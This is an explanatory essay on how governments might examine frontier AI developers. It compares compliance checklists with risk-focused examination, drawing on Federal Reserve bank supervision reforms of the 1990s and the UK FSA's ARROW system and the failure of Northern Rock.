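# Risk-Focused and Compliance-Checking Examination of AI Developers

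## What examiners check: rules, records and risk management

In a compliance-checking examination, a government official tests a firm against a fixed list of requirements. In a risk-focused examination, the official concentrates on the firm's largest risks and judges how well the firm manages them. Bank supervisors have long used both methods. Governments that want to inspect developers of the most capable AI models face the same choice.

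Suppose a law requires an AI developer to publish a document describing how it tests its models for dangerous abilities. One examiner finds the document on the company's website, confirms that it has the required headings and was published before the deadline, and records that the company has complied. Another examiner asks whether the tests would reveal a dangerous model. She looks into how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities, who saw the results, and what happened the last time a result was worse than expected. Any two examiners would reach the same answer from the website check, which takes an afternoon, but two competent examiners could spend weeks investigating the tests and still disagree.

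### Supervision, examination and direct testing

An examination is a planned inspection of one firm that ends in findings or a rating. It is part of supervision, the continuing oversight of particular firms by officials who can obtain private information and decide how to act on it. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, traces this combination of access and discretion to the oversight of banks. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level and look at a new product before it goes on sale. They can then offer informal advice, require a change or begin formal enforcement. They often write a supervisory finding, a statement of a weakness they expect the firm to correct.

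Examiners can rely on a firm's reports or do direct testing, which means checking the underlying records or repeating a test themselves. One form of direct testing in banking is transaction testing, in which examiners might pull individual loan files to see whether the loans are as sound as the bank's reports suggest. At an AI developer, an examiner might rerun a test of a model's abilities or read the raw transcripts behind a summary score.

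Both methods use direct testing. A compliance-checking examiner samples records to learn whether the firm met a requirement, while a risk-focused examiner samples them to learn whether the firm's account of its own risks is credible. For this reason, the US Federal Reserve's 1996 letter to its examiners, *Risk-focused Safety and Soundness Examinations and Inspections*, keeps some testing in every examination. Examiners use it to verify that internal policies are adequate and that staff follow them, that management reports are accurate and complete, and that internal controls are reliable. They test less where risk management is adequate or the risks are minimal, and much more where they find weak controls or believe that managers have been less than candid.

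### How the rule reads and how the examiner tests

A principles-based rule sets an outcome or general duty and leaves the method to the person or firm. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is one example, whereas a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a specific rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives AI examples of both. A specific rule might require developers to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol, while a principles-based rule might be that AI systems "should be safe and secure".

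In *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, Julia Black (2010) argues that the wording of a rulebook and the daily practice of a regulator can vary independently. Officials can apply very detailed rules flexibly, according to their purpose, or treat a broad principle as a checklist. In finance, regulators apply both detailed rules and broad principles in both of these ways.

US bank examiners, for example, use both methods to check compliance with a single anti-money-laundering rule. A bank must report every cash transaction of more than $10,000, according to *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2021) by the FFIEC, the council through which US bank supervisors agree on common examination procedures. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes the item-by-item check. The examiner draws a sample of reports and determines whether the bank filed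 each within 15 calendar days, whether the contents are accurate and complete, and whether the bank keeps copies for five years.

Examiners decide how much of this checking to do based on risk. Under the FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning*, the examiner first reads the bank's own assessment of its money-laundering risks and the results of its independent testing, which internal auditors or outsiders carry out. If that testing is good enough, she may rely on it and do less herself, but she must still do some testing in every examination cycle. Procedures from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank supervisor, similarly let examiners raise or lower their scrutiny according to the bank's risk profile and the quality of its independent testing (OCC 2025).

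The best-documented case of a principle drifting towards a checklist is the requirement to treat customers fairly, set by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator. *Principles based regulation* (Black, 2007) describes how the FSA, without writing new rules to spell out the principle, pressed firms to run programmes with recognisable stages: define fair treatment, find the gaps, write an action plan, carry it out and monitor the results. The FSA then gave firms until the end of March 2007 to reach the "implementing" stage. A supervisor who asks only whether a firm met that deadline is checking compliance, even though the rule itself is a single general duty.

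Enforcement can also turn a principle into a rulebook. Black observes that a firm working under a principle always risks interpreting it differently from the regulator. If the regulator punishes every such difference, firms will demand detailed requirements to protect themselves.

The FSA's rules on conflicts of interest illustrate the remaining combination, a general duty that requires examiners to judge a firm's risk management. According to Black, firms had to review their businesses, work out where conflicts could arise and set up measures to manage them. The regulator did not supply a complete list of conflicts, so an examiner had to judge whether the firm had found the ones that mattered. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, use that term for rules like these, which require firms to do their own planning and internal rule-making towards a public goal.

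The same four combinations are possible at an AI developer. The requirements in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Specific rule: run a named cyberattack test before each release and file the result within 30 days | Principles-based rule: keep the risk of serious cyberattacks using the developer's models acceptably low |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance-checking examination | Confirm that the developer ran the test on every release and filed on time | Confirm that the developer has a written policy on cyberattacks, a responsible executive and an annual review |
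| Risk-focused examination | Ask what prevents a release from skipping the test, and rerun the test where that process looks weakest | Judge whether the developer knows what its models could do for an attacker, and whether its safeguards would hold |

An examiner working only under specific rules may conclude that a firm manages a risk badly but has broken no rule. Black points out that the regulator then has no basis for enforcement. If a law requires only that a developer publish a safety document, an examiner who considers the document useless may only be able to try to persuade the developer to improve it.

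### Two meanings of "risk-based"

Regulators often describe their work as "risk-based". In *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Cary Coglianese suspects that the phrase is popular partly because it is ambiguous. The phrase has two common meanings in supervision.

Risk-focused examination can mean spending more examiner time on firms that pose more risk. Toronto Centre's *Risk-Based Supervision* (2018), a guide for financial supervisors, reproduces tentative figures from the Central Bank of Ireland. A firm whose failure would do the most damage gets eight person-years of supervision, while one in the medium-low category gets between 0.1 and 0.2. These starting figures depend mostly on how much harm a failure would cause, and supervisors adjust them for each firm's condition.

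Even to rank risks this way, a regulator must decide what to aim for, and risk analysis cannot settle that. Coglianese imagines a regulator that can act on only one of several hazards. One carries a 10% chance of a $100 loss, an expected loss of $10. Another carries a 50% chance of a $60 loss, or $30 expected, and would cost $25 to deal with. A third carries a 70% chance of a $40 loss, or $28 expected, and would cost only $10. The regulator could fairly call any of three choices risk-based. It would pick the $100 hazard to address the worst possible loss, the $60 hazard to address the largest expected loss, or the $40 hazard to get the most benefit for its money.

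"Risk-based" can also mean judging a firm's own risk management, which is the core of a risk-focused examination. An OCC handbook lists both meanings: examiners make sure that banks have appropriate risk management systems, and the agency devotes the most resources to the areas of highest risk. *Managing regulatory risks and defining the parameters of blame*, a study of Australia's financial supervisor, argues that risk-based regulation and the oversight of firms' internal controls go together.

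Regulators that focus on the riskiest firms often judge risk management too, for a practical reason. *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) explains that the scores regulators use to rank firms usually combine the danger inherent in a firm's business with the quality of its management and controls. A regulator that wants such a score must form some view of management, but it can base that view on little more than the firm's record of past violations. Regulators can also adopt either practice without the other. A food inspectorate could visit the riskiest kitchens most often and use the same hygiene checklist on every visit. A supervisor with only five AI developers to watch could assign the same number of staff to each and have all the staff judge risk management.

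### What there is to judge at an AI developer

Federal Reserve examiners look for four elements in a bank's risk management: active oversight by the board and senior managers, adequate policies and limits, adequate systems for measuring and reporting risk, and thorough internal audits and controls. AI developers have rough counterparts to all four, though these are newer and less standardized.

The policies and limits are in the safety framework, the developer's written policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had published a framework as of May 2025. The frameworks typically cover catastrophic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system.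 An examiner might ask whether the thresholds are clear enough to tell when a model has crossed one.

Measurement depends on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a serious cyberattack. An evaluation done with too little effort can miss an ability the model has. Safeguards keep a dangerous ability from causing harm: training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how customers use it, and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. A risk report is the developer's own written assessment of its models' risks and the adequacy of those safeguards. Its nearest equivalent in banking is the management report, which examiners check for accuracy by direct testing.

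An internal audit team checks whether other staff follow the company's policies. Toronto Centre gives supervisors criteria for judging such a team, including skilled staff, independent reporting lines and active follow-up on findings, with grades from "strong" to "weak". Few would need rewording for an AI developer. An examiner would also want to know which person or committee has the authority to stop a release when the evidence warrants it, whether their pay depends on the launch date, and whether anyone has ever used that authority.

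Homewood and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of review of AI developers, which are similar to the two examination methods. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. Homewood and colleagues have in mind reviewers hired by the company, rather than examinations by a supervisor. Because the company writes the requirements, one with an undemanding framework can pass a compliance review easily. A checklist written by government would avoid this problem.

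Checking and judging also overlap in practice. Homewood and colleagues describe how a reviewer can take the framework as it stands, convert it into a list of controls and check that each exists, or convert it into a set of processes and rate how mature each one is. Rating maturity takes judgement. The evidence matters as much as the method. In the least demanding version of their proposal, the reviewer sees only material such as public documents and organisation charts. A reviewer can't tell from an organisation chart whether a capability evaluation works. In the most demanding version, the reviewer also gets internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code.

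### How each method can fail

A checklist can cover only what its writers foresaw. If they had public releases in mind, it may omit internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any release. An examiner could then complete every item without examining the company's most capable model. Schuett and colleagues say that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but warn that they become outdated quickly and encourage a box-ticking attitude. Black borrows the phrase "hit the target and miss the point" from research on British hospitals, where it described what managers had learned to do.

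Examiners can also be wrong, and different examiners can rate the same weakness differently, which Toronto Centre calls a serious challenge for any system built on judgement. Some may be too trusting. Wills lists deference to the industry among the main dangers of supervision, and considers it most acute where firms can pay far more than the government. Such deference is a mild form of regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve or defer to the industry it oversees. Experience may do little to correct these errors where disasters are rare. A developer with poor controls may go years without an accident, and Black and Baldwin note that regulators cannot easily draw reliable probabilities from rare events.

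The Federal Reserve's method creates another risk, because examiners do less direct testing where they judge risk management to be adequate. If that judgement is wrong, they have also cut back the work most likely to reveal the error. The FFIEC requires examiners to do some testing in every cycle, but this reduces the risk only slightly, since examiners have wide discretion over what they test and how large a sample they take.

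## The Federal Reserve's change from checking loans to judging controls

The Federal Reserve is the central bank of the United States and one of the country's bank supervisors. Examiners at its 12 regional Reserve Banks inspect state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System and the holding companies that own most American banks. Until the 1990s, these examiners judged a bank mainly by checking its loans. In three letters between 1995 and 1997, the Federal Reserve told them to spend more time examining how each bank managed its risks.

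### Examining a bank loan by loan

Under the older method, examiners visited most banks once a year. They reviewed a high percentage of the bank's business and commercial property loans one at a time to judge their quality and whether the bank had set aside enough money for losses. They also compared the bank's reports to regulators with its general ledger, the master record of its accounts. Supervisors usually did little at the bank for the rest of the year unless a crisis arose or the examination had revealed serious problems, according to DeFerrari and Palmer's *Supervision of Large Complex Banking Organizations*, a 2001 article in the Federal Reserve's journal.

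Examiners summed up their conclusions in a rating called CAMEL, after its five parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity (the ability to meet demands for cash). They scored each part, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

This older method required judgement as well as compliance-checking. Examiners often planned their work from checklists in a manual, according to *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations* (2000) by GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress. But they also had to judge whether a borrower, such as a property developer, would repay a loan. These judgements were about the loans themselves, and so about the bank's condition on a particular date. In its letters of the 1990s, the Federal Reserve asked examiners to apply more of their judgement to the people and systems that produced the loans.

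GAO had already criticised the older method in *Bank Examination Quality* (1993), after record numbers of bank failures had pushed the federal deposit insurance fund into deficit. Its auditors reviewed the working papers from Federal Reserve examinations of ten banks. They generally found that examiners had read enough loans to be reasonably confident that managers had identified all the significant problem loans. But the examiners had not systematically identified and tested internal controls, such as requirements for approving a loan, at any of the ten banks.

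The Federal Reserve's manual contained questionnaires about controls, and it advised examiners to verify the answers to the most critical questions by observation or testing. At the large banks, examiners had completed questionnaires for only a few areas, and GAO found no evidence that they had verified any of the answers. Examiners said they relied mostly on what bank staff told them and on what they saw of the bank's operations.

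GAO argued that weak controls precede bad loans, so examiners who wait for bad loans will act too late. In one case, examiners rated a bank's management as reasonably satisfactory in 1987, although they had found inadequate accounting controls, breaches of the bank's own loan policy and many violations of law. They lowered the rating to unsatisfactory in 1990, after the bank's loans and finances had deteriorated. GAO also cited its own study of 39 banks that failed in 1988 and 1989, of which 33 had serious control problems that regulators considered a significant cause of failure. That study covered only failed banks, so it doesn't show how many healthy banks had the same problems.

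GAO wanted a set of required procedures for testing controls and a separate rating for them. The Federal Reserve disagreed. It replied that bad loans were the overriding cause of bank failures, so a thorough loan review was the best use of examiners' time, and that experienced examiners could decide for themselves how closely to look at controls. By 1996 the Federal Reserve had introduced a separate rating, but it still let examiners choose the procedures.

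### Why the Federal Reserve changed its method

The Federal Reserve gave its main reason for the change in Supervision and Regulation letter SR 96-14, issued in May 1996. New financial instruments let banks shift their risks rapidly, and periodic testing of transactions could not keep up. A bank's loans change over months, but its exposure to interest rates can change in an afternoon if it trades derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something such as a rate or a currency. An examiner who values the bank's positions in March may know little about them by April. Knowing how the bank sets its trading limits and who enforces them should stay useful for longer.

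Large banks were also growing quickly. DeFerrari and Palmer report that the ten largest banking organisations held 26% of the industry's assets in 1989 and 49% in 1999. By then the ten largest also accounted for nearly 95% of the industry's derivatives, measured by the face value of the contracts.

The Federal Reserve also wanted to reduce the burden of examinations on banks, and examination staff told GAO that they did not have the resources to examine every risk at a bank in depth. The speed of markets is a good reason to examine controls as well as loans, but it does not justify examining fewer loans. Doing so is safe only if the controls are as good as they appear, and much of SR 96-14 concerns how examiners should check this.

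### From risk assessment to scope memorandum

A risk-focused examination starts in the examiners' office, where they identify the bank's significant activities. They read earlier examination reports, the bank's strategic plans and internal reports, its board papers, and coverage by the press and stock analysts. They also ask what changes the bank's managers plan. They have to include activities that do not appear on the balance sheet, as many derivatives did not.

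Examiners then estimate the type and quantity of risk in each activity. The Federal Reserve's main types were:

- credit risk, that a borrower will not repay
- market risk, that prices or interest rates will move against the bank
- liquidity risk, that the bank will run short of cash
- operational risk, from fraud, faulty systems and breaches of controls
- legal risk, from lawsuits and contracts that a court will not enforce

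The Federal Reserve originally included a sixth type, reputational risk, but removed it in 2025. One activity can involve several types. Lending always carries credit risk, but a bank that makes mortgages to resell them also takes market risk, and one that documents its loans poorly takes legal risk.

To judge the quantity of risk, examiners look at an activity's size and revenue. For loans, they add up late payments and look for heavy lending to a single industry or region. For trading, they look at how much revenue has varied and at the results of the bank's own models. The Federal Reserve warned that even a small activity may be high-risk because it is new to the bank or because its exposure is hard to measure.

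Examiners next make a preliminary judgement of the controls over each activity, based on past findings and the bank's policies and reports. This judgement is still a hypothesis, and they use it to decide how much direct testing to plan. They give the most scrutiny to activities that matter greatly to the bank or whose controls look rudimentary.

The lead examiners set all this out in a scope memorandum, a written plan for the examination. It summarises the last examination, the bank's strategy and new products, its management structure and its performance since the last visit. It then lists the examination's objectives, the activities and risks to cover, the procedures to perform and each team member's work. In 1997 the Federal Reserve added that the memorandum should state how far examiners intended to rely on the bank's own risk management and audits.

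This document matters more in a risk-focused examination than in one that follows the same programme at every bank, because examiners who concentrate on the largest risks also choose what to leave out. GAO noted in 2000 that examiners might review some parts of a bank only by reading internal audit or management reports. If examiners write down their choices and reasons, a senior colleague can challenge them before the visit, and others can trace a mistake afterwards.

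### How trust in controls determines testing

On site, examiners check whether the controls work as the documents describe. In every examination, they also review the bank's internal audit work. They meet the auditors, read their working papers, and judge whether the auditors are competent and independent of the business they audit.

If the risk management for an activity looks sound, examiners run a relatively small number of tests to verify it. If the tests confirm this, they base their conclusions about the activity on management's own assessment of the risks rather than measuring those risks again. If their first inquiries or tests raise material doubts, they place no significant reliance on the bank's system and must test enough transactions to measure the exposure independently.

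When examiners doubt managers' candour, they also do much more testing and follow up with steps such as extra audit work or enforcement action. This makes sense because the rest of the method depends heavily on what managers tell them.

The letter illustrates the rule with commercial lending. Examiners had traditionally read a large number of business and property loans because lending was so risky for a bank. Under the new method, they read fewer if the bank's credit administration (its process for approving, documenting and monitoring loans) seems satisfactory. They may choose the loans by statistical sampling. They compare their opinion of each loan with the bank's internal rating and check whether staff followed the bank's policies.

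If examiners' own ratings of the sampled loans match the bank's, they can accept the bank's ratings for the loans they did not read. If the sample raises doubts, they should generally read more loans until they understand the level of risk, can tell whether the bank has set aside enough for losses, and can describe in detail what is wrong with the process.

Suppose a bank has 2,000 loans and has overrated 5% of them. If an examiner picks 60 loans at random, the chance that all 60 are rated correctly is about 0.95^60, or just under 5%. A sample with no overrated loans is therefore fairly good evidence that the bank overrates fewer than 5% of its loans. But the sample has only a 3% chance of including any particular loan, so if the bank's survival depends on a handful of very large loans, the examiner needs to look for those deliberately.

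Reduced testing could still be extensive. In one examination that GAO reviewed, examiners sampled 59% of a bank's commercial loan portfolio but did not specifically target commercial property loans. They relied partly on tests from a year earlier, when examiners had sampled 70% of the property loans above $25 million and 20% of the smaller ones and found no major differences between their ratings and the bank's. They also relied partly on the work of the bank's own staff. The bank had been quick to downgrade weak loans, and its internal auditors had found no widespread weaknesses in a review that included 61% of the property loans.

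GAO said that one of the regulators' main challenges was to keep examiners' assessments from being overly influenced by the bank systems they relied on. A bank that misunderstands a risk will probably leave it out of its internal reports, and an examiner who plans her work from those reports may miss it too.

### Compliance with law and the mix of methods

Under the new method, examiners still had to assess compliance with the relevant laws and regulations at every examination, but they could vary how they did it. The letter's example is a federal requirement that banks obtain property appraisals. At a bank with a formal compliance department, examiners could read the audit findings, review how the bank ordered and checked its appraisals, and sample some of them while reading loan files. They would test more appraisals at a bank with a poorer record or no compliance department.

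The Federal Reserve left less discretion over when to check compliance with some laws. For example, every full-scope examination had to include a review of compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.

SR 96-14 still called direct testing reliable and essential, and ended by promising that the Federal Reserve would seek an "optimal mix" of testing and reviews of risk management. The letter gave no formula for the mix, so examiners had to find it separately for each bank and activity.

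### Rating a bank's risk management

Six months before SR 96-14, the Federal Reserve's *Rating the Adequacy of Risk Management Processes and Internal Controls* (SR 95-51, 1995) introduced a separate score for risk management. Examiners began assigning it in January 1996 and gave it significant weight in the management part of CAMEL. The Federal Reserve pointed out that profits, loan quality and capital depend partly on events outside managers' control. A separate score lets an examiner criticise a profitable bank for weaknesses that have not yet caused losses, which the examiners in GAO's 1987 case had failed to do.

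The score covers the four elements of sound risk management. The table lists some of the signs the Federal Reserve told examiners to look for.

| Element | Signs of sound risk management |
|---|---|
| Oversight by the board and senior managers | Directors understand the main types of risk and approve important limits. Managers review the risks of a new product before the bank offers it. |
| Policies, procedures and limits | Policies cover all the significant activities and make clear who is accountable. Managers revise them when the business changes. |
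| Risk measurement, monitoring and information systems | Reports cover every material risk and reach managers in time. Staff document and test the assumptions behind the measurements. |
| Internal controls | Traders do not process or record their own trades. Auditors are independent, and someone verifies that managers have corrected serious weaknesses. |

The guidelines warn examiners not to treat these signs as a checklist of requirements for every bank. A small bank whose senior managers are involved in daily operations may need only basic written policies and a few regular reports. A large international bank needs detailed limits, frequent reports and a risk management staff independent of the people making loans and trades.

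The five scores run from strong to unsatisfactory:

1. Strong: managers identify and control all major risks, including those from new products and changing markets.
2. Satisfactory: there may be minor weaknesses, but managers have recognised them and are dealing with them.
3. Fair: risk management has important gaps that have kept the bank from fully addressing a significant risk.
4. Marginal: the bank generally fails to identify, monitor and control significant risks in many important respects.
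5. Unsatisfactory: effective risk management is critically absent, and managers and directors have not shown that they can put this right.

The difference between a score of 2 and a score of 3 matters most in practice, because a 3 calls for more than normal supervisory attention. To choose between them, an examiner must decide whether a weakness is minor and whether managers are really dealing with it. An examiner can't make either decision from a checklist, so the score depends on the examiner's skill and independence.

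Examiners recorded the score and their reasons in a confidential section of the examination report. In the sections open to the bank, they described any serious problems and the steps needed to correct them. If a problem threatened the bank's safety, such as a failure to separate critical duties, they could warn that the Federal Reserve would act unless the bank corrected it. This could include formal enforcement against the bank or its directors and officers.

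### Year-round examination of large banks

SR 96-14 noted that the Federal Reserve was already examining many large companies in stages over a year. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-Focused Framework for Supervision of Large Complex Institutions* (SR 97-24, 1997) made this practice a formal programme. The programme generally applied to institutions with at least $1 billion in assets, a wide range of products and operations that came under several supervisors. Examiners could carry out a series of targeted reviews, each covering one activity, business line or legal entity, and combine the results in an annual assessment of the whole organisation.

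The handbook that came with the letter, the Federal Reserve's *Framework for Risk-Focused Supervision of Large Complex Institutions* (1997), called for one Reserve Bank official to act as the "central point of contact" for each institution. This person kept up with the bank's condition and plans, coordinated the various supervisors and made sure earlier concerns were followed up. Examiners also began to follow business lines across legal entities. A large bank might run all its trading as one business even though the trades belonged to several subsidiaries, so an examiner who looked at one subsidiary at a time could miss the overall risk.

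To plan their reviews, examiners filled in a risk matrix. For each significant activity they first judged the inherent risk, meaning the risk before taking account of any controls. They then judged the strength of the risk management and combined the two, using this guide:

| Inherent risk | Combined risk if risk management is strong | If acceptable | If weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate or high | High | High |
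| Moderate | Low or moderate | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Low | Low | Low | Low or moderate |

Commercial property lending, for example, usually has high inherent risk. Cautious lending standards, a strong internal loan review and a good early warning system might bring the combined risk down to moderate. Acceptable controls would leave it high, and even strong controls could not make it low. The guide therefore limits how much a good opinion of management can reduce an examiner's concern about a high-risk activity.

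The Federal Reserve also developed examination modules for ten areas, including loans, trading and information systems. Each module started with core questions, such as whether the bank's reserve for loan losses was adequate. Examiners had to answer every core question and write down their reasons, but could choose which of the suggested procedures to use. If they found weaknesses, they could use further procedures, and then had to estimate the financial effect and consider what action to take.

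In 1999 the Federal Reserve set up a more intensive programme for the 25 to 30 largest and most complex organisations. DeFerrari and Palmer describe full-time teams, typically of four to ten experienced examiners and analysts, with specialists available in fields such as credit risk modelling. Each team updated its risk assessment at least quarterly, and some of the largest banks gave their team direct online access to internal reports. A team would generally order a targeted review when a business line had both high risk and poor controls, was new, had expanded significantly or had suffered serious operational problems. It could also order one when it lacked information about a business line's controls.

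Examiners took time to put these plans into practice. For its 2000 report, GAO looked at examinations of seven large banks. The OCC, which supervises nationally chartered banks, had examined its four in stages throughout the year. The Federal Reserve had examined its three as of a single date and monitored them between examinations, although officials said that some Reserve Banks had since begun to examine banks year-round. GAO cautioned that its results did not necessarily apply to other large banks.

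GAO's *Bank and Thrift Examinations*, testimony to Congress from October 1997, called the new emphasis on risk management and controls generally appropriate, but added that GAO had not fully assessed how effective it was. GAO's 2000 report focused on how the two agencies' programmes worked and the challenges they faced, and did not measure whether the programmes had made banks safer.

Examining banks one at a time also made it harder to notice a problem that many of them shared. In the late 1990s, supervisors and bankers warned that lending standards had become too lax, according to a Federal Reserve paper (1998), yet on-site examinations did not seem to reveal much deterioration in loans or in the management of credit risk. To resolve the doubt, the Federal Reserve had to organise a special review of selected types of loans across a number of large institutions, comparing lending in the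 second half of 1995 with the second half of 1997. It was still introducing the risk-focused method during those years, so the episode is weak evidence against either method. By 2001 it was running similar joint exercises for the largest organisations, in which examiners reviewed one business activity or control function at several banks and compared the results.

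## The UK's ARROW system and the failures of Northern Rock and RBS

In the UK, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) relied on firms to manage their own risks even more than the Federal Reserve did. It scored each firm with a system called ARROW and used the score to decide how closely to watch that firm. Two large banks failed under this system, Northern Rock in September 2007 and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in October 2008.

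The FSA investigated its own work in both cases. Its internal auditors concluded in March 2008 that staff had applied the system badly at Northern Rock. Its 2011 report, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland*, concluded that staff supervising RBS had largely done what the FSA asked of them, but that the approach itself was deficient.

### How ARROW scored a firm

ARROW stood for Advanced, Risk-Responsive Operating FrameWork. The FSA used it to estimate how far each firm threatened the regulator's four legal objectives: confidence in the financial system, public understanding of it, protection of consumers and the reduction of financial crime.

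Ross (2007), then the FSA's director of strategy and risk, explained in her talk *Four core elements of risk management* that the FSA set a problem's priority by multiplying its impact if it occurred by the probability that it would occur, in effect ranking problems by expected loss. She added that the FSA did not try to eliminate risk entirely, because doing so would impose prohibitive costs on firms and consumers.

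The FSA generally used a firm's size as a proxy for impact, since the failure of a large firm would hurt more customers and damage confidence more. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public bodies for Parliament, described the resulting supervision in its April 2007 report, *A Review under Section 12 of the Financial Services and Markets Act*. Each of the 1,000 largest firms had its own supervisor, and a team of eight supervised the banking group HSBC. Smaller firms dealt with the FSA mostly by letter and through a call centre. A computer checked small firms' returns against 24 criteria and alerted staff to anything worrying.

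Large banks always scored high for impact, as RBS did throughout the period the FSA later reviewed. The probability score therefore mostly determined how closely supervisors watched one large bank compared with another, and it required much more judgement than the impact score.

Supervisors estimated probability by grading four groups of risk as low, medium-low, medium-high or high. They also considered any spare capital and liquidity that could help the firm survive a shock.

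| Group | Examples of what supervisors graded |
|---|---|
| Environment | The economy, legislation and competition |
| Business model | Customers and products, ownership, staff, IT systems, credit and liquidity risks |
| Controls | Procedures for accepting customers, security of client money, IT security, controls on credit risk |
| Oversight and governance | Compliance monitoring, strategic planning, management and culture |

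The NAO reproduced a sample matrix showing how supervisors combined the grades. Its rows cover three subjects: the firm's treatment of customers and conduct in markets, its operations, and its financial soundness. For financial soundness, supervisors first graded the risks in the business itself, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash. They then graded the controls over those risks, the compliance staff and auditors who checked the controls, and the senior managers in charge. After allowing for spare capital and liquidity, they arrived at a "net probability" that the firm would get into financial trouble. They did the same for the other two subjects and combined the results into a single grade.

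The sample firm has several high grades and a larger number of low ones, and its overall grade is medium-low. Because the final grade gave credit for controls that reduced risk, a firm with a risky business could still do well if supervisors thought highly of the people running it. A single grade can also hide a fatal weakness. A bank might treat its customers fairly, run reliable computers and make sound loans, yet fail within days because it cannot replace its short-term borrowing.

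### From score to letter

For a large firm, an ARROW assessment was a form of examination. Supervisors planned a visit, carried it out and took their conclusions to a panel of colleagues, who could challenge them. The FSA then wrote to the firm's board about the main risks it had found. From 2006, a panel also reviewed the plan before the visit.

The letter came with a risk mitigation programme, the FSA's list of supervisory findings. For each issue, the programme gave the outcome the FSA wanted, the action needed, whether the firm or the FSA would take it, and the deadline. Supervisors who trusted a firm's managers might only ask for confirmation that the work was complete, or let the firm choose its own remedy.

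The FSA fully reassessed firms every one to four years, waiting longer for those that seemed safer. Between assessments, supervisors of large firms held planned meetings with managers, which the FSA called "close and continuous" supervision. A central department read the firms' regular returns on capital and liquidity, and told supervisors only about breaches and other warning signs.

Outsiders could rarely check the scores. In its handbook, the FSA discouraged firms from disclosing their assessments, saying that anyone who used them for another purpose might be misled.

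### A favourable audit

The NAO found that the FSA had a coherent approach to assessing risk and could compare firms as different as banks and insurers. At the NAO's request, the FSA compared the hours its staff had recorded on each firm between November 2003 and October 2006 with the firm's risk score. The correlation was fairly strong, and the NAO concluded that the FSA appeared to be allocating its resources effectively. Ed Balls, then a Treasury minister, said the review showed that the FSA was "a world leader in a number of areas".

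This test could not show whether the scores were right. The FSA produced both the scores and the hours, so the correlation meant only that its staff spent more time on firms it considered riskier. The chart was also too coarse to reveal neglect of a particular firm. It covered everything from tiny firms to international banks, and each step on its axes was a tenfold increase, so a bank that received a fifth of the attention it should have had would still have appeared fairly close to the trend line.

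In the NAO's survey of FSA supervisors, nearly 80% of respondents thought the FSA usually identified the key risks, but only 46% thought it usually allocated its resources appropriately to deal with them. Another 46% said it sometimes did. The NAO also warned that the system depended on the quality of supervisors' judgements, but it did not test those judgements by examining a bank itself. Northern Rock failed five months after the NAO's report.

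### The regulatory dividend

In 2006 the FSA began offering firms what it called a regulatory dividend. A firm could earn one by persuading supervisors that it was well managed, had effective controls and dealt openly with the FSA. In return, it might get lower capital requirements, less frequent assessments or a less intensive mitigation programme. Supervisors might also rely more on its senior managers.

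Unlike the Federal Reserve, the FSA did not require any direct testing of the controls it trusted. It also rewarded firms for cooperating. A cooperative firm is easier to supervise, but its managers may misjudge its risks just as badly as managers at other firms.

The FSA later called the dividend flawed and potentially dangerous. The dividend had rewarded firms for cooperation and adequate controls, which the FSA decided should have been the minimum for every firm.

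### Northern Rock and the three-year gap

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender in Newcastle that had once been a building society, a lender owned by its customers. It had ambitious growth plans and thin profit margins. It raised much of its money by borrowing in financial markets and selling investors securities backed by its mortgages, rather than relying mainly on savers' deposits.

Those markets seized up in August 2007. In September the Bank of England had to provide emergency lending, and savers rushed to withdraw their money in the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) held the directors chiefly responsible and called their business model reckless, but it also criticised the FSA.

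The FSA's internal auditors studied how its staff had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. A panel of managers made an important mistake in February 2006, when it considered the bank's latest ARROW assessment. The supervisory team had proposed holding the next full assessment in two years, but the managers chose three, according to *FSA's many failings*, Pollock's (2008) analysis for BBC News. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, later told MPs that he considered this inadequate, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*.

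The FSA also gave Northern Rock no risk mitigation programme, so there was no list of weaknesses for the bank to correct and its supervisors to follow up. Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm without such a programme, according to *The blame game*, an article in the Independent (Moore, 2008).

The panel was poorly placed to see the danger. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) points out that the panel's information pack met the FSA's requirements, but those did not include any serious financial analysis. A comparison with other banks might have drawn attention to Northern Rock's growth targets, thin margins and dependence on markets. The panel singled out few issues for continuing attention, one of which was the approaching retirement of the bank's finance director. The auditors could not establish whether the analysis behind the assessment was sound because staff, contrary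 to standard practice, had kept no formal records of key meetings.

Without a mitigation programme, supervision of Northern Rock depended on "close and continuous" meetings. Supervisors held only eight from the start of 2005 to 9 August 2007. Moore reports that five took place on a single day and two were by telephone. He puts the average for the five largest retail banks at 43 during the same period in 2007. The table compares Northern Rock's figures with estimates that FSA staff later made for RBS and a group of similar banks.

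| Close and continuous meetings | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | 0 | 1 | 7 (to 9 August) |
| RBS | 25 | 25 | 33 |
| Average for RBS's peer group | 41 | 59 | 62 |

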